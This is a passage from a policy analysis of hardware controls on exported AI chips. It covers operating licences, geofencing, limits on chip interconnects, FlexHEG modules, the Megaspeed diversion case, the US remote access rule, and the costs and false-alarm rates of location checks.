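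BIS has not promised that customers who use Fleet Intelligence will get licences faster or more often. Until BIS says how much weight it gives to the tool's results, a neocloud in Malaysia has to accept the tracking without knowing whether it will get more chips in return.

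## Mechanisms that would limit or disable a chip

Location checks do not stop a smuggled chip from working, so some researchers and lawmakers want chips that slow down or stop working when an unauthorized user has them. The Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require such chips.

Two think tanks set out the main ideas in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed operating licences for exported AI chips. Ten days later, RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that introduced the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper examined how offline licences and limits on which chips can exchange data at high speed could restrict the use of American-designed chips, along with possible attacks and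 defences.

### Operating licences

An operating licence resembles the product key for paid software, except that it expires and the chip itself checks it. CNAS's design relies on a security module, a small protected processor that decides whether the rest of the chip may run. The process could work like this:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator writes a licence for one particular chip, with an expiry date, and signs it with a secret signing key.
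2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip.
3. The security module checks the signature, the chip's identity and the date. It also checks that the firmware is genuine and up to date.
4. If everything is in order, the chip runs. Otherwise the module blocks it.

Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the owner could load the licence from a disk, without connecting the chip to the internet. Keeping a chip offline is the easiest way to evade a ping-based check, but it would not evade this scheme, because the licence would still run out.

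Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, suggested six-month licences that the chip would check whenever it started up. The chip would need a timer that its owner could not set back, and Foster said Nvidia's modules already contain one. An owner could avoid a check made only at start-up by never restarting the machine, so a stricter design would repeat the check while the chip was running.

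The licence could also run out with use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, CNAS, 2024) describes a chip that counts its operations and slows or stops once it has done the authorised amount of work. An H100 working at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days, or longer if it was often idle.

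Shorter licences reduce how long a smuggled chip keeps working, but they create more work for lawful owners and licence issuers. If a chip is useful for five years and its licence lasts six months, a smuggler who diverts it just after a renewal gets a tenth of its useful life. Monthly licences would cut that to under 2%, but a lawful owner would need 60 renewals instead of ten, and any of them could fail.

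Nvidia might not have to design a new chip to begin. It could add a licence check through a firmware update if the chip rejects unsigned firmware, blocks a return to older versions, and has secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions, and a basic licence check could be ready within a year. Nvidia would have to install it before export. Foster said Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on whether a debug mode can bypass the firmware check. Exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

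### Geofencing

With geofencing, the chip answers a timed challenge, and the issuer renews its licence only if the reply shows that the chip is in a permitted area. In a more automatic version, the chip measures its distance from several landmarks and slows down if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted area. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* drafted a security certification that chips could earn partly by being designed to lose much of their performance if moved to a forbidden destination.

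An automatic geofence could wrongly limit a chip whose location is uncertain. A lawful chip in Hanoi, for example, may have a connection too slow to rule out that it is in China. Officials who received a report could test the chip again, but the geofence would slow or stop it even though it had not moved.

Foster would put the landmark inside the data centre. If a trusted device there got a signed reply within 10 microseconds, the chip could be no more than 1.5 km away. He thinks a locked-down iPhone on the building's network could serve as this device, querying each chip in turn and finding its own position by satellite. That would solve the problem of borders unless a smuggler took the phone to Shenzhen with the servers and fed it false satellite signals. To guard against this, the issuer should also time the phone's replies from outside the data centre.

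### Limits on the links between chips

A bandwidth limit would let a smuggled chip run but keep it out of a large cluster. In RAND's version, called a "fixed set", each chip could communicate at high speed only with partners chosen in advance. A chip would check another chip's identity before opening a fast connection. If the other chip was not in its set, the two could exchange data only slowly.

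Slower links between chips would hinder training because the chips working on a large model constantly have to share their corrections to it. In a simplified example, a model has 70 billion numbers and the correction to each takes up two bytes, so a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending that set once takes about 0.16 seconds over a link of 900 gigabytes per second, and 140 seconds over a link of one gigabyte per second. Over 100,000 rounds of training, the time spent sending corrections rises from about four hours to 162 days.

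Software can recover much of that loss. Researchers have trained models on groups of chips that work separately and share corrections only every few hundred rounds. If the chips in the example shared corrections every 500 rounds, the slow link would add about eight hours. A milder limit did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed links that Nvidia made for China.

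CNAS wants the exporter to be able to adjust the limit as training methods change. It sees the mechanism as a way to sell powerful chips to partly trusted buyers who do not need a huge cluster. Those buyers, and smugglers, could still run trained models on small groups of chips. Someone would also have to approve each replacement chip, about 45 a year for a set of 10,000 at the replacement rate mentioned earlier.

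### Sealed modules that enforce agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would let governments change the rules a chip enforces. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) starts from the problem that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure nobody can break them. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for open-source designs that anyone can audit and that would withstand tampering even by a state.

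*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. The participating governments agree on a set of rules and send it to the processor, which checks that the chip's work complies. A rule might forbid very large training runs that had not passed a safety test. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rules, or block work that broke them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

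Aarne and Petrie doubt that governments could simply adopt commercial security modules for this. Chipmakers hurry their products to market and design them to resist weaker attackers, and buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. Rival countries might therefore design a new module together and make one another justify each choice. Or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the parts might be affordable if it raised the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

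Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

FlexHEG is a complicated system to use for export controls, which the United States imposes without China's consent. It makes more sense for a treaty whose members all want proof that the others are complying. But a sealed module that could enforce a treaty could also enforce an ordinary operating licence, so export controls might benefit from the same research.

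### What exists so far

Many of the technologies needed to limit or disable a chip are already in commercial products. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple can check that their firmware is genuine, and some companies can remotely turn off features that a customer has not paid for. Apple uses similar hardware to keep unauthorised software off the iPhone. Protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip is still missing, and CNAS says manufacturers do not usually design commercial products to provide it.

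It proposed adding protection in stages. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution on exports to countries where diversion is common. The next generation of chips would be tamper-evident, so any attempt to open one would leave a permanent mark. Full tamper-proofing would come later. Tamper evidence is useful where inspectors can visit, such as at a data centre in Johor, but it does little about a chip in Shenzhen, where no American inspector will look for the mark.

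CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious work. As noted earlier, Scher and Thiergart estimated less than two years for one tamper-resistant mechanism. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) instead considers installing separate verification hardware in data centres, and says checks on AI work there could be possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. All of these estimates depend on somebody starting the work, so they do not predict when such chips will go on sale.

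Specialists have been cautious about feasibility. In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on several of these mechanisms. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, lists possible attacks and open questions for each, and concludes that the mechanisms need more research to be robust at scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale and found that engineers had still examined little of the hardware that policy papers rely on.

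Location checks are already in commercial use, but published work on operating licences and sealed modules for AI chips still consists mainly of designs.

### When the lock fails on a lawful customer

If one check in 10,000 wrongly flagged a chip, a reporting system covering 100,000 chips would raise about ten false alarms in each round. Someone at Nvidia or BIS would have to inquire into each one, but the chips would keep working in the meantime.

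With operating licences, the same error rate is much more serious. If a cloud company is training a model on 4,000 chips and all of them have to renew, the chance that at least one wrongly fails is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Chips in a large training run work in step, so losing one can halt the whole job until engineers replace that chip. A fault at the issuer could stop all 4,000 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the company would lose $192,000 a day, and its tenants might lose more.

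Good design would prevent most of this. Owners could renew weeks before the expiry date, and a chip could slow down for a while before it stopped. But a grace period would also let anyone with a smuggled chip use it for longer.

The key that signs licences is a more serious weakness. A stolen device key lets someone impersonate one chip, but a stolen signing key lets them forge licences for every chip that trusts it. The issuer could switch to a new key and send lawful owners an update, but smugglers would refuse it, and their chips would go on accepting forged licences indefinitely.

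That theft would unlock smuggled chips without disabling lawful ones, because an extra licence doesn't harm anyone who already has one. To shut down lawful chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences expired, or steal the key that signs firmware and send out a malicious update. Long licences would give the issuer months to recover from an attack on renewals, but a malicious update could take effect at once. Reber's warning about a single point of failure was a weak argument against location checks, but it is a strong one against mechanisms that can disable a chip.

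### What a broken lock is worth

A smuggler gains more by defeating an operating licence, which restores the chip's full value, than by defeating a location check, which gives them a clean record. In the Malaysian case, the buyer was paying about $50,000 for each H100, so 2,400 locked chips would be a loss of $120 million, and a bypass could be worth nearly that much.

Whether a bypass is worthwhile depends on how its cost is spread:

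cost per chip = *F* / *N* + *c*

*F* is the cost of discovering the method, *N* is the number of chips and *c* is the cost of applying it to each one. If a team spends $10 million finding a software flaw that is almost free to use, the cost per chip is about $4,200 for 2,400 chips and $100 for 100,000. If every chip needs $60,000 of laboratory work, the method won't be worth using for any number of chips.

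Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, argues that using chips to enforce export controls can work only if the cost of an attack grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. He doubts that designers can easily meet this condition, because software in protected parts of a processor often has flaws, a state can extract and study it, and the manufacturer cannot count on patching a device that its opponent owns. CNAS cites the iPhone's security chip as one that has resisted attacks well, but Rohlf replies that a government trying to get around export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

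Nvidia has sold hardware with a lock of this general kind. In February 2021 it began shipping gaming cards that roughly halved their own speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that the cards would remain available for gamers. The limit failed within weeks on one model. Across the wider range it held at least partly until May 2022, when miners regained full speed.

The comparison is loose. The mining limiter had to recognise one kind of computation among many, while a licence check only has to verify a signature and a date. The cards were also consumer products, and Nvidia could tolerate a failure that left some gamers unable to buy one. Both differences suggest that engineers could make a better lock for AI chips. But an H100 costs more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest of those cards, and the people trying to unlock it might have a government's help.

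A lock that lasted fifteen months would also have some value on an AI chip. Nvidia replaces its best chips every year or two, so the lock would cover much of the time when a smuggled chip was most valuable. It would do more harm than good only if the US government had approved riskier sales on the assumption that it would hold. Burga writes that all such mechanisms carry some risk of circumvention, and he would not use them to justify selling restricted chips to China or Russia. CNAS had been more open to the idea in January 2024, when it suggested that lower-risk Chinese customers might get licences more easily if the chips were secure.

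### The comparison with digital rights management

Some critics would object to a chip lock even if it worked perfectly. They compare it with digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that publishers put on films, music and e-books to control how buyers use them. Rohlf makes the comparison mainly on engineering grounds, because both systems are meant to enforce the seller's terms on a machine in someone else's possession.

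Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that temporary licences for AI chips would let a manufacturer or the US government decide what a company or university may do with hardware it has paid for. Vipra compares this to DRM, which tied customers to particular suppliers and weakened the idea that people own what they buy. Vipra expects governments to extend that power to more and more purposes, as police forces have done with facial recognition, and thinks officials could use it to favour some companies over others.

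Vipra also doubts that such chips could build trust between rivals. Other countries could not rule out that the United States was making unrestricted chips for itself or keeping a backdoor into theirs. This would give them a reason to develop their own chips, and the controls might then fail against China while still giving governments and manufacturers more power over everyone else.

CNAS argues that the design can limit the power to disable chips. It wants licences for data-centre chips, with only limited measures on consumer hardware if export controls ever extend to it, and it rejects the secret access that made the Clipper chip notorious. An expiring licence "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", because a chip with five months left on its licence keeps running for those five months even if the issuer wants to stop it. Issuing a licence might also require agreement from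 several governments and companies. FlexHEG's supporters add that open designs would let other countries look for hidden controls.

This deals with sudden or secret interference, but only partly with the objection about ownership. An issuer who cannot stop a chip today can still decline to renew its licence, and the owner will know that when they buy it. Six months' notice may not reassure a hospital or a ministry that plans five years ahead. The strongest reply is Burga's argument that without secure chips, BIS has to restrict sales to dozens of countries because some of their companies might be smugglers. A buyer in Malaysia might reasonably prefer a chip that needs renewal to no chip at all. But a buyer in Japan, whom BIS would have approved anyway, would only lose by the change.

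### Foster's plan to license chips

Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. Newsroom America reports that someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. Foster has not published the bill's text, so his 2025 talk is the best guide to his plans.

Foster said other democracies would not accept Donald Trump alone deciding who could run AI chips. He proposed dividing the key that signs licences among six countries that control essential parts of the supply chain. Any four could combine their shares to issue a licence. A thief would then have to steal four shares, and the system would still work if one government were lost, such as Taiwan's after an invasion.

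The same arithmetic determines how many governments can block a licence by refusing to take part:

| Countries needed to issue a licence, out of six | Countries that can block one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |

With Foster's choice of four, no single government could stop a customer's chips, but three acting together could. A lower number would better protect lawful owners against a political refusal, but would make it easier for a few careless or corrupt officials to license smuggled chips. The division would protect only the licences. If Nvidia alone still signed the firmware, it could remove or change the check without asking any of the six, and the US government could pressure Nvidia.

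Foster also wants the licences to do more than stop smuggling. He expects that owners of large clusters will have to report how they use them, and governments could insist on this when licences come up for renewal. An owner who stopped reporting, he said, could expect to discuss it "next time your license is renewed". In the long term, he wants countries to use international safety conferences to negotiate the conditions for running AI chips. Vipra warned that controls introduced for one purpose would spread to others, and Foster presents that wider use as a main reason to build them.

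## Routes that location checks do not cover

A company in Beijing can train models on a chip that never leaves the Malaysian data centre where its owner registered it. The company does this through remote access, which means using a chip over a network from another country, usually by renting it. Pings and inspections will correctly show that the chip is at its registered location.

### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

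Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud at the centre of the diversion allegations, had at least one very large Chinese customer. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a combined $13.3 billion (the headline uses Singapore dollars). That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so Megaspeed must have spent much less than that on chips.

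According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed the biggest hardware orders with Aivres Systems. Aivres is a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023.

| Recorded orders | Price | Approximate number of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3,450 H100 servers | $843 million | 27,600 |
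| 3,066 H200 servers | $746 million | 24,500 |
| 249 GB300 Blackwell systems | $804 million | 17,900 |

The last column assumes eight chips per server and 72 per Blackwell system. The Blackwell systems were probably full racks, since they cost about $3.2 million each. If Aivres delivered everything, Megaspeed received about 70,000 chips, nearly 30 times as many as the Malaysian broker moved in the case described earlier. Most of the planned data centres were in Malaysia, where one agreement covered 96 megawatts of capacity for seven years. Others were in Thailand and Indonesia.

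Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the customer that appears repeatedly in the records. Two entries from March 2025 show refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Another Apex entry covers 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres in one purchase, so it probably bought them to rent to Apex, though the matching number is not proof.

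The records do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether anyone in China logged in to it. Reuters also could not establish which deals went through or whether the companies had any required US licences.

Smuggling is a separate accusation. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, smuggled Nvidia chips that ended up in a Shanghai data centre. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers partly on Megaspeed's behalf. The records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China.

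The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

### What a location check would have shown

| Question about Megaspeed | What regular pings could have shown |
|---|---|
| Did the chips reach Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia? | Yes or no, once someone had installed and connected them |
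| Did some later go to Shanghai? | Which chips had stopped answering from South-East Asia, and when |
| Did Apex rent them? | Nothing |
| Who used the computing power Apex paid for? | Nothing |
| Who really owned Megaspeed? | Nothing |

Pings would therefore have helped investigators test the smuggling allegation, but the rental business would have passed every location check. If a few hundred of the tens of thousands of chips on record had stopped responding at the same time, BIS would have had a list of serial numbers to ask about.

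Inspections have the same limit, since counting servers does not show who is logged in to them. In December 2025, Megaspeed said that on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The inspectors may have been right about the chips they saw, and Bloomberg may also be right about Shanghai if the chips in question were moved after the inspections or were never inspected. The Commerce Department has since passed its investigation, which began in late 2024, to the Justice Department.

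### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not cover renting chips to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. But rules introduced in 2023 restricted shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, so a deal like Apex's was not necessarily lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

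The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, attaches a licence requirement to the chips. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on physical shipments.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in the world needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Apex would count as Chinese because Alibaba owns it.

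"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or 95 servers. If the 2,248 modules in the Apex entry were servers with eight H200s each, they would total almost 24 times the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

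A change of use can also require a licence. For example, if a neocloud in Johor bought 4,000 H100s for local customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still revise the terms.

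Compliance depends first on what sellers and operators find out about their customers. A licence application lists the customers a data centre expects to serve, which may have changed a year later. Malaysia is one of five countries where most buyers now need a licence anyway, so BIS will at least see many of them in advance. For a neocloud in Japan, the outcome may depend on whether the exporter knew about a Chinese tenant.

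Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that Nvidia has promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Those visits are meant to confirm that products stay where the rules permit, but a rented chip can be used remotely without leaving a permitted location. The company also backs efforts in Congress to give the remote access rules a basis in law.

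### Checking who rents a chip

Finding a prohibited user requires identifying the customer or examining what the cloud company sold. Shortly before the rule appeared, Avellar and Grunewald considered four such checks. The first two are know-your-customer checks, in which a seller establishes who a buyer is and who owns it.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
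| Independent audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of the computing capacity supplied to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

It is easier to establish where a chip is than who is using it. None of the four checks is rated "high", the rating that Avellar and Grunewald give to pings and on-site inspections. By their definitions, a sophisticated adversary could evade any of the four.

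Exporters already collect documents to confirm that a buyer is not a front company. An enhanced version of this check would use specialised software to search corporate filings for links to blacklisted organisations. Avellar and Grunewald consider this useful before a sale but not for continuing monitoring. They designed the checks mainly for chip exporters. They suggested that cloud companies could run similar checks if BIS began to regulate cloud access, which it now has.

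An audit of capacity can catch a cloud company that hides a customer altogether. Suppose a company has 4,000 chips and names three tenants, none of them Chinese. In a 30-day month, it has about 2.9 million chip-hours to sell. If the tenants' invoices cover 1.5 million chip-hours but the electricity bill suggests that the chips were almost always busy, the auditor should ask who used the rest. A location check helps by confirming that all 4,000 chips are in the building. But the auditor would have to see tenants' names and contracts, which many tenants expect the company to keep confidential.

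Even an accurate audit identifies only the customer named on the contract. A Chinese laboratory could have a local director set up a company in Singapore that rents from a cloud reseller, which in turn rents from the neocloud in Johor. The neocloud would know only the reseller, and the reseller would have a Singaporean customer whose filings are in order. The laboratory's staff can connect through a server in Singapore so that their network addresses look local. Such layers need not look unusual. Megaspeed's records, for example, include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between its own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

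A shell company that rents chips also has less to conceal than one that buys them. It doesn't have to relabel servers, disguise freight or fill a warehouse with replicas before an inspection. If a neocloud closes the company's account, the owners can open another under a new name.

Their main difficulty is money. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour used earlier, renting 760 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month, and a company that spends that much without staff or products is easy to question. The owners could divide the rental among several shell companies and unconnected providers to keep each data centre below the threshold. That would slow a large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. The methods that let chips share corrections less often would recover some of the lost speed. It is also unclear whether data centres would count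 as linked if only the customer had connected them.

Location checks do not cover remote access, which also makes them less useful. If a Chinese company can rent thousands of H200s in Malaysia, stopping a shipment to Shenzhen may only change how it gets its computing power. Renting is still less bad for Washington than smuggling, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer on the day it discovers the customer has deceived it, whereas a smuggled chip may keep running for years. Checks that pushed Chinese users from smuggling to renting would therefore leave them more exposed to enforcement.

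### Chips exported before the checks

The Chip Security Act would not cover chips already abroad unless their owners resold or moved them. Nobody has published a count of these chips, but Megaspeed's records show orders for about 52,000 H100 and H200 chips alone, all placed before any requirement existed. That is roughly half the number of chips that Fleet Intelligence now covers worldwide. The Act would not reach chips already smuggled into China either.

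This gap limits how many chips tracking can cover, but it does not make tracking less useful for new chips, and the gap should shrink over time. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. If exports of computing power doubled every year, each year's shipments would about equal all earlier shipments combined, so roughly half the exported computing power would be subject to the requirement a year after it began. With slower growth, reaching that share would take longer. The older chips would matter less as newer ones outperformed them, though an H100 can still train a useful model.

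### Chinese-made chips

Chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves will not contain an American mechanism. They also make tracking less valuable, because a smuggled Nvidia chip matters less to a buyer who can get something nearly as good at home.

By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the rest, equivalent to roughly 1.3 million H100s, came from all other sources, including legal imports. If capacity from those other sources doubled and smuggling stopped, the share from chips already smuggled would fall to about a fifth.

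In 2025, Transformer cited reported efforts by China to triple its production of AI chips the following year. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the magazine that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still "far better than anything that China can produce domestically". Producing more chips would not close that gap by itself, so the loss of value is likely to be gradual and to affect older Nvidia models first.

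### Licensed sales and the will to restrict

Tracking is harder to justify for the H200, because BIS has been willing to license its sale to China since January 2026. An H200 located in Shanghai may have been sold under licence, and an investigator would need a register of licensed serial numbers to tell it from a smuggled one.

Megaspeed's largest H200 order works out to about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in China in its last quarter before shipments stopped would be around 80,000 chips. The number could be higher, because Megaspeed's price covered complete servers. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong are a much larger stock. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so this stock would nearly match Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

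BIS attached conditions to licences for sales of this kind. A Federal Register notice caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to US customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Location pings cannot show whether a Chinese cloud company is meeting that condition, and BIS reportedly has little freedom to investigate inside China.

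Tracking loses most of its original purpose for H200s that BIS would license anyway. Legal supply should reduce demand for smuggled H200s, as long as Beijing lets the chips in. The case for tracking Blackwell chips is unaffected, because the United States still restricts their sale to China.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification "only makes sense as a policy lever" while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. He warned that this "may not exist for much longer". Miller likewise saw the White House giving more weight to American companies' market share.

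The January decision on the H200 supported their reading, but the remote access rule and the export control bills in the December defence package are evidence against it. If the president signed the package in December 2026, the AI Overwatch Act would require a block on Blackwell sales only until June 2028, six months after the Chip Security Act's first deadline. BIS could keep the restriction after that, or loosen it as it did for the H200.

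## Whether an imperfect check is worth its cost

Few people in this dispute claim that a location check would stop every smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald, who recommend one, think an imperfect check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. The two sides disagree about how much it would raise the cost of evasion and how much it would cost honest buyers.

### What each side expects

Supporters expect the check to produce leads. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS now looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, so these methods work. But they depend heavily on someone noticing or talking, whereas a location check would flag missing chips routinely.

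Early leads would be most valuable against a buyer who keeps ordering. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If deliveries were evenly spread and BIS had stopped them after two months because location checks had never shown the first chips in India, about 5,300 of the 8,000 would not have been delivered.

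Supporters also expect the check to raise smugglers' costs. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. GeoComply sells location technology and would profit from a mandate, but the Malaysian and Supermicro cases fit the paper's argument.

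Hoefer, by contrast, expects legitimate companies to spend time and money on unproven tracking systems and on reporting false positives, while sophisticated smugglers keep hiding behind resellers and complicated financing. He calls this "regulatory theater". CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so they would have to explain why many chips weren't reporting. C4ADS (2026) found several routes into China still active after years of restrictions, which gives the critics some support.

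The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. It responds to the complaint about burdens by arguing that each company could choose the method that suits it best. That choice would help honest companies, but it would also help dishonest ones unless BIS ruled out the weaker methods.

Smugglers will certainly adapt, and they will take the cheapest way around the check. The check therefore raises their costs only by the price of that workaround, which is close to nothing for a small reseller but much more for a ring that wants to keep using the same company.

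### What the check would cost

The published cost estimates look inconsistent, mainly because they cover systems of different sizes.

| Estimate from | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | A software-only scheme, set up and maintained for several years | Under $1 million in total |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Firmware development | Under $1 million |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | A network of landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
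| CSET, 2026 | A central ping-based system, with inspections to follow up leads | "Feasible but non-trivial" |

Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 IAPS paper for both of their figures, yet one year of their cheapest network costs more than IAPS's total for several years. The number of landmarks probably explains much of the gap. CSIS gives the same annual range for a network of 100 to 500 servers, or $25,000 per server a year. Brass and Aarne, who wrote the 2024 paper, thought several dozen landmarks would be enough and suggested that chip designers start with the chips most at risk of diversion. Thirty-six landmarks at $25,000 each would still cost $900,000 a year, so the 2024 total must also assume much cheaper servers. That is plausible, because a basic rented server can cost a few hundred dollars a year, though one that has to withstand attacks by a foreign government would cost more.

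R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis from a free-market think tank, reports that CSET allows for between 39 and 500 landmarks, a range that covers both sizes of network. At $25,000 each, they would cost between $975,000 and $12.5 million a year. CSET's system also includes servers to collect the reports, a certified third party to run everything, and inspections, none of which is in the IAPS total. IAPS's "relatively cheap" and the description "non-trivial" may both be fair, because they refer to the costs of different systems.

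The cost also depends on whether engineers build the check into software, firmware or hardware. R Street Institute reports that CSET compared all three. Signing the replies in ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure. Building the function into hardware is the most secure, but it does nothing for chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, and R Street Institute objects that it is merely the least bad of the three.

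Cost estimates for new hardware do not apply to a firmware check. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that embedding location tracking would raise the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5, partly because final programming requires secure rooms. Nvidia already puts device keys into its AI chips, and an extra $3 would add only 0.01% to the cost of a $30,000 chip. The $500 million or more that CSIS cites is the cost of designing an entire leading AI chip. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million, as do Avellar and Grunewald.

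The direct cost is a weak objection to the check. The most expensive landmark network would cost $125 per chip per year if spread over 100,000 chips, or about 0.4% of a chip's $30,000 price, and $12.50 if spread over a million.

The larger cost may be the staff time spent dealing with the check. CSIS lists separate export compliance procedures, audits, incident response plans, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total, which depends greatly on how often the check raises a false alarm.

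### An illustration of false alarms

Suppose exporters have shipped 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. The check flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. These rates are invented for the example.

- True flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- False flags: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980
- Share of flags that are real: 900 / 2,880 ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the check correctly clears 98% of lawful chips, because lawful chips outnumber diverted ones 99 to 1. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

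| Chips diverted | Lawful chips wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1% | 50% | 900 | 49,500 | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |

The 50% row is within reason, because Brass and Aarne thought that more than half of chips might fail a single test at the strictest speed assumption. A rate of 2% would require nearby landmarks and repeated tests. The diversion rate is also unknown, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Diversion is concentrated in certain countries and trades, so a flag from a new reseller in a transit hub deserves more attention than one from an established cloud company in Germany.

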